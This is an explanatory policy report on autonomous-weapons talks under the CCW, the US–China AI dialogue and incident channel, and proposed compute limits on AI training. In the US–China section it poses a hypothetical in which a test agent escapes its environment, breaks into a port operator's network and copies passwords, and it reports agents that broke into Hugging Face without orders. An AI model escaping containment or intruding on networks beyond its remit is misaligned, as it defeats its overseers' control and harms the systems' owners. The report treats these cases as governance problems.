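Their best-known success is the ban on blinding lasers. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently damage an enemy soldier's eyes from a distance. The United States was preparing to produce one, and a Chinese company offered another for sale in 1995. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) campaigned for a ban. The United States changed its position in September 1995, and the parties adopted a protocol in October, before any army was confirmed to have blinded soldiers with such a weapon in war.

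The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they needed most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. They lost little by giving up the banned kind, since a soldier with a rifle could already stop an enemy. Autonomy is much more useful to them than blinding lasers were. For example, a drone that picks its own targets can carry on when jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. The laser ban therefore proves that the parties can act early, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up something they want.

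### Twelve years of talks

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 governments adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The 2021 Review Conference was supposed to go further, but Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the parties agreed only to recognise the 2019 principles and keep talking.

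In 2023 governments told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the official record (United Nations, 2025). This let them work on the content of possible rules before deciding whether the rules would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the slow schedule. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the coalition said it suspected that some states wanted a long mandate to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where they have no veto.

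The group's chairman, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. The group met formally for only ten days a year. Procedural disputes also disrupted the Convention's other business, and its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the group's draft of July 2026, which took this approach. The first tier prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, the second tier required human judgement and control, realistic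 testing, and predictable and reliable performance.

The ICRC supported the draft but thought it mostly restated existing law. It proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

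The ICRC's example for the second rule is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the troops are aboard, but not after it returns to civilian service. Suppose that this has a 5% chance of happening in any given hour. If a weapon strikes 12 hours after its user last checked, the chance that the bus has become civilian is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A tank is still a military target after 12 hours. A time limit would also reduce the risk to the bus, and would leave armies more freedom than a rule that excluded buses as targets. The ban on targeting people would restrict armies more, since much of the fighting on land is against infantry. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, but a government that expects to defend a long front with too few soldiers may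 accept that risk.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of a session that ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The Swissinfo newsletter *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) described the result as a definition and certain basic principles.

The definition developed from one in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon could meet this earlier definition even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. A United Nations transcript shows that in den Bosch put on record how to read the final version before the group adopted it. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. This is stricter than the laser protocol, under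 which a government can argue that it designed a laser for another purpose. A weapon appears to fall outside the definition if soldiers choose a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but falls inside if they give it a type of target to look for and it selects which ones to attack.

The group found it harder to agree on wording about human control. Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control", while American policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The group settled on a requirement for control and human judgement, which governments interpreted differently. Turkey said that this created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control,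 according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under these readings, a commander who sets limits before launch and does nothing afterwards might satisfy the requirement, as would a person who approves every strike.

Russia, the United States and others also weakened the draft, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) recounts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch had already dropped one paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should"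 risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria, which wanted a treaty, regretted losing that paragraph and later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The Review Conference in November

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report carried by WGCU.

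Support for a treaty was broad, but counts varied with the question asked. NPR counted at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* put support for binding rules at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Reports conflict on France and Germany. NPR listed them among the supporters of a timetable. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian article, listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The Antena 3 article also reported that China was willing to consider a protocol. That may commit Beijing to little, because in the past it has proposed banning only weapons so autonomous that nobody could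 stop them once they had started.

Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. American officials also said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

The parties reached agreement after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some delegations had refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In English-language reports, the word in the mandate is "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to draft the instrument and can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews'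 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "pushing the can down the road" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Nakamitsu has a point, since the earlier mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the group must work by consensus, so Russia can block the text in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

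### Is the existing law of war enough?

Russia argues that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing reason for additional restrictions. The first point is undisputed. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town already breaks the law. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, which may be true of some, such as a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a city.

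Governments disagree about what existing law requires. A 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but Turkey, the United States and Israel are not parties to it. Turkey said in September that each state should carry out such reviews according to its own obligations. States rarely publish their reviews, so one army could approve a weapon that another had rejected without either knowing the other's reasons.

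Autonomous weapons also make it harder to hold someone responsible. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately shoots a prisoner. But if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a surrendering soldier as a fighter, the commander may have intended a lawful attack, the programmer may have written the code years earlier, and the prosecutor may be unable to prove that either was reckless. A rule naming the person who must set the limits on where and how long the weapon operates would make such cases easier to prosecute.

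Governments that favor relying on existing law would have a stronger case if they were willing to write down what that law requires of a commander using an autonomous weapon. The United States came closest in 2021, when it said that a non-binding text could clarify this. But a binding protocol that only repeated existing law would not add much either, so the ICRC's two proposed additions matter more than whether the rest of the text is binding.

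### Checking a software setting

Suppose an attack drone finds a vehicle, marks it on a screen and waits for its operator to press a button. If a programmer removes the wait, the drone becomes fully autonomous, though it looks the same from the outside. An inspector could read its code, but its owner could load a different version an hour later. Turkey has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be difficult to verify in this way. The problem is harder than counting warheads under New START, when inspectors could open a missile and see physical objects to count.

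Attacks are not much easier to judge afterwards, because a crater does not show whether a person approved the strike. Burkhalter reported that in August the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used a weapon that targeted people without human intervention. Campaigners, however, cite a growing number of reports that armies have deployed autonomous weapons.

The September definition helps a little because it covers what a weapon can do. An accuser would have to prove only that the weapon had an autonomous setting, not that an army had used it. Physical evidence can also help. A drone with no radio or cable link after launch cannot receive a person's approval, so if it searches for targets, it must choose them itself.

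States could also require each weapon to keep a sealed record of every attack, including who approved it and what they saw. An army could give an international body a digital fingerprint of each record as soon as the record was made, without revealing its contents. If investigators later asked for the record, they could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The army could still fail to register an attack, and a record of approval does not prove that anyone thought about the decision. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 20 seconds to consider each target.

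If outsiders could prove only one violation in 20, the 5% risk of exposure would be well below the 20% needed to deter a state with 10 to gain and 40 to lose. A protocol without inspectors, like the laser protocol, would therefore probably not stop a government determined to cheat in a war. It could still influence armies whose lawyers take treaties seriously, and companies that want to export to those armies.

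### Votes, a declaration and summits

Governments that want rules have won large majorities in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states. In its disarmament committee, 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Later resolutions had the support of 156 states in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and 163 in October 2026. The requests have become more direct. In 2025 the Assembly asked the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for them to negotiate an instrument. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one.

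In February 2023 the United States started its own initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, forbids no weapon and has no system of verification. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

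The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI the same month. The summits also produced non-binding documents, each with less support from the great powers than the last.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

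Supporters of voluntary rules often argue that such rules can attract powers that would refuse a treaty. The summits gave this argument some support in 2023, but by 2026 both the United States and China had declined to endorse a text that would have imposed almost no legal obligations on them.

### The landmine route

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to leave the Convention if it fails. The landmine ban is a precedent. In 1996 the Convention's parties tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere. They finished it within a year, under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

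The treaty's parties destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade in them almost ended. The treaty also changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. The United States, for example, largely stopped laying antipersonnel mines and reduced its stocks. But the stigma against mines has not stopped Russia from using them extensively in Ukraine, nor did it stop the United States from agreeing in November 2024 to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

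Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, with effect between December 2025 and February 2026, because they feared an attack by Russia, which was not bound by it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this pressure sooner, since the countries most likely to stay out are also among the leading developers, and the weapons are becoming more useful every year. Stigma against a weapon also depends on evidence of its use. A doctor can recognise a mine injury, and a clearance team can photograph the mine, but neither can easily tell whether a drone selected its target without human control.

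A treaty outside the Convention would still have some advantages. It could include the ban on targeting people that the Geneva group left out, and its members could refuse to export such weapons and stop their companies from supplying parts. They could start in the General Assembly, which voted by majority in 2016 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states ignored that treaty, and the same would most likely happen here if the drafters aim for a complete ban. A narrower treaty, limited to weapons that target people, might attract some of the countries that build drones. Its supporters could draft it while the Geneva group works towards 2028, and Russia could no longer stop them by blocking consensus.

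## US–China and UN talks on the risks of advanced AI

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly, outside the 128-party convention in Geneva. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither measure limits the AI systems the two countries can build. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar arrangements during the Cold War to keep accidents and misunderstandings from leading to war. The United Nations has its own scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, but the United States is suspicious of both.

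### Crisis channels before AI

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the Moscow–Washington hotline. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because a written message gave the recipient time to translate it and think. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each government knew the other end was staffed.

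The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes to help it. President Johnson told Moscow where the planes were going, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. But leaders could also use the hotline to lie. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed its leader. When President Carter protested over the hotline, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

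The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent accidents between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other at close range. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy. The two navies exchanged complaints through their attachés and met every year to review them.

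By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations probably explain part of the fall, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened over Afghanistan. The agreement could not settle legal disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

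American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts during crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

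The equipment was not at fault in either case. Chinese officials may need their leaders' approval before they can say anything in a crisis. Some Chinese analysts also argue that crisis channels make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, which Beijing wants to discourage. That argument applies less to an AI accident, because Beijing would gain little by leaving one unexplained.

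### The US–China record

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) partly attributes this to the make-up of the delegations and recommends that each country pair senior officials with technical experts.

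The clearest commitment so far came six months later, at a meeting in Peru in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but neither said how far it extends. For example, if a program assessed whether a radar signal was an incoming missile and recommended a response, a president would still make the decision, but the program would heavily influence it. An analyst at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify specific red lines.

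Talks resumed under President Trump. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese government confirmed on its website, gov.cn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, took charge of the dialogue. They held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

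The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and China did so the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical texts, in which they said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and create a channel for incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

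On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that they might also discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

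Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their nuclear declaration with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place.

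### Written commitments and one-sided reports

| Subject | Who has stated it | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear-use decisions (2024) | Both governments | Whether it covers AI that gives warning or advice |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | The agenda and what the talks should produce |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Which incidents count and who answers |
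| Sharing of testing practice (November 2026) | Bessent | Which tests and which models |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent | "Involved" and "major military actions" |

The understanding on military decisions is the most ambitious item in the table and the least well documented. According to VOA, it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions.

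Bessent's wording is also inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks out a single truck, while the second might cover only the opening of a war. "Involved" is as vague as the wording on human control that governments accepted in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

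The American account warrants some caution. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that in September the White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". If American officials overstated agreement on a word, they may also have overstated agreement on a military commitment. But Beijing does not appear to have contradicted Bessent, and his description fits both Xi's remark and the 2024 statement. The two presidents probably discussed the subject and agreed in general terms. However, there is no text that a Chinese commander could check to see what his government had promised, or that an American official could cite if he suspected a violation.

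Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said the Chinese military wanted AI so that it could make decisions faster than its enemies. Even a short written list of decisions reserved for people would help. It could start with launching missiles at another nuclear power's territory, attacking its satellites and disabling its command networks.

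### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. Without orders from anyone, the agent escapes from the test environment, breaks into the network of a Chinese port operator and copies its passwords.

The first problem is who would handle a warning. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The company would have to notice the escape and tell an American agency, and officials would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report. The Treasury leads the dialogue but does not defend computer networks. In China,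 the warning might have to pass from He Lifeng's trade officials to the security services and then to the port. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation will require matching institutions on both sides that can define risk thresholds and speak with authority.

The company may also be slow to find out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the American company Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't work out until about a week later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

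A delay matters because an early warning is much easier to believe. Suppose that Chinese officials think 20% of American intrusions of this kind are accidents and the rest are espionage. Washington reports 60% of the accidents. It passes off a spying operation as an accident in only 5% of cases, because doing so gives the operation away. If a warning arrives before China has noticed anything, the chance that the intrusion really is an accident is

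0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 75%.

If China finds the agent first and asks for an explanation, spies have nothing left to hide and might claim an accident half the time. The chance then falls to

0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 23%.

A speaker at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned that major powers trust each other so little that each could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

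A useful warning would cover which systems the agent had reached, when it got in, how to recognise it and whether the company had stopped it. It would not have to include the model itself or how the company trained it. Disclosing the security flaw that let the agent in is more difficult, because China needs to know about it to repair the port's network, but American intelligence agencies may be using the same flaw elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off in weapons inspections.

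Washington might therefore prefer to say nothing. If a warning would do it 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and silence would do it 40 if China traced the agent, then silence is less harmful on average whenever the chance of tracing is below 5/40, or 12.5%. A government would be least inclined to report agents that leave few traces. China might also stay silent after finding the agent, because a complaint would reveal how well it monitors its networks and because it might want to watch what the agent did next.

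Governments have been tempted to stay silent before. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials announced nothing abroad until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. That September, states adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI agent emits no radiation for other countries to detect, so the United States and China would need other ways to encourage warnings. For example, they could promise not to treat a warning as an admission of legal responsibility, which would make sending one less legally risky.

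The two governments would also have to decide whose agent it was. Developers in China release many models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer might know less about the attack than the hospital did. Requiring each country to report incidents involving its own models would not work well here. It would be better to let whoever discovers an attack ask the other side for technical help.

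Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The United States had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That threshold is high, and each side would decide alone whether an incident met it. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms but also more practice in using the channel. The operators of the Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour. An exercise with a simulated breach would show within a day whether the AI channel reached anyone who could act.

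### Chips, speed and trust

The most immediate obstacle to the talks is American control over advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power from the chips without importing them. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own chips.

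Analysts disagree about what US chip export controls mean for AI safety talks with China. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, argues that publicly presenting Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and theft will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls out of the talks and discuss only shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems.

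MacCarthy and Schonander have the better plan for the incident channel. The hotline worked even though the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. Mallaby's trade makes more sense for a larger agreement, but Washington would be giving up a measurable advantage for promises it cannot yet verify. Trump has indicated he will keep the export controls and might sell China only older chips, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

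Beijing could still suspend the channel in protest over chips. China cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and broke off the nuclear consultations two years later. Placing the AI dialogue under the trade negotiators may add to this risk, because a quarrel over tariffs could easily spread to it. The advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and have the confidence of their presidents, which diplomats and engineers may lack.

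Neither government wants to slow down. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After Shenzhen he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". In 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2030. This reluctance to slow down is a smaller obstacle to the channel than to any limit on training, because the two countries can warn each other of an accident without slowing down. It does make testing practices harder to share, because the other side can also learn from a good test for dangerous abilities what to look for in its own models, and Bessent says American companies must stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones.

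American officials have little confidence that China would answer a call, because past calls went unanswered, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American goodwill. Each side could test the other at little risk by naming an office, publishing its working hours and reporting a minor incident that would be harmless to admit.

### The UN panel and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can impose rules or inspect laboratories.

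The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American. An American diplomat said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. When the bilateral dialogue began in September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China wants the UN to have the central role. In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

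The American objection is weak against the panel, which can only publish its findings. It is stronger against restrictions that might follow, because governments without leading AI companies form a large majority in the Assembly and would lose little from them. But refusing to take part gives up influence over the panel's conclusions. The two American members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their government.

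A series of AI summits, separate from the ones on military AI, has produced only voluntary statements.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' promise to work on thresholds for severe risks | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
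| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The New Delhi declaration had the most support, from 88 countries and organisations, but catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject. The United States and China both signed the first and last declarations, though the last committed them to less on safety. The summits' more lasting product is probably the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, which appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit.

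UN forums include the countries that the US–China channel leaves out. If an American AI agent broke into a Brazilian bank's computer systems, the Brazilian government could not use a line between Washington and Beijing. The UN already runs a directory that more than 100 governments can use to find each other's contacts for serious cyber incidents. Adding AI incidents to the directory would not require a new regulator, so Washington would find it difficult to object to the change as global governance.

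## Proposed limits on training advanced AI and how they could be verified

Neither the US–China dialogue nor any treaty limits the AI models that either country builds. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and in 2026 several companies that build the most advanced models began to support slowing down. Most proposals concern training, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. The draft treaties measure training by compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

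### A halt, a slower pace or neither

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. That limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about four times as much to train.

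An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. More than 1,200 of them urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

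In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI progress now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without orders. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two would be more useful today because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

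Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection applies to a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that careful companies can build it safely, would also count against a worldwide pause, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the claim about safety.

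The two governments whose consent matters most have reacted badly. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has refused to freeze its nuclear arsenal while it is behind, and it would have the same reason to refuse an AI slowdown. MIRI's draft asks far more of both countries but treats them more equally, since it grants each a veto and gives up the American lead.

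### Why the proposals count compute

A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly than a limit on training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to define in advance, and domestic laws already use it. The European Union allows training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but places extra duties on the developers, and California does the same above 10²⁶.

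Large amounts of compute also require specialised chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues report that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone bought them. China is building its own supply chain, so it would have to admit inspectors too.

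Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. This is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The company needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

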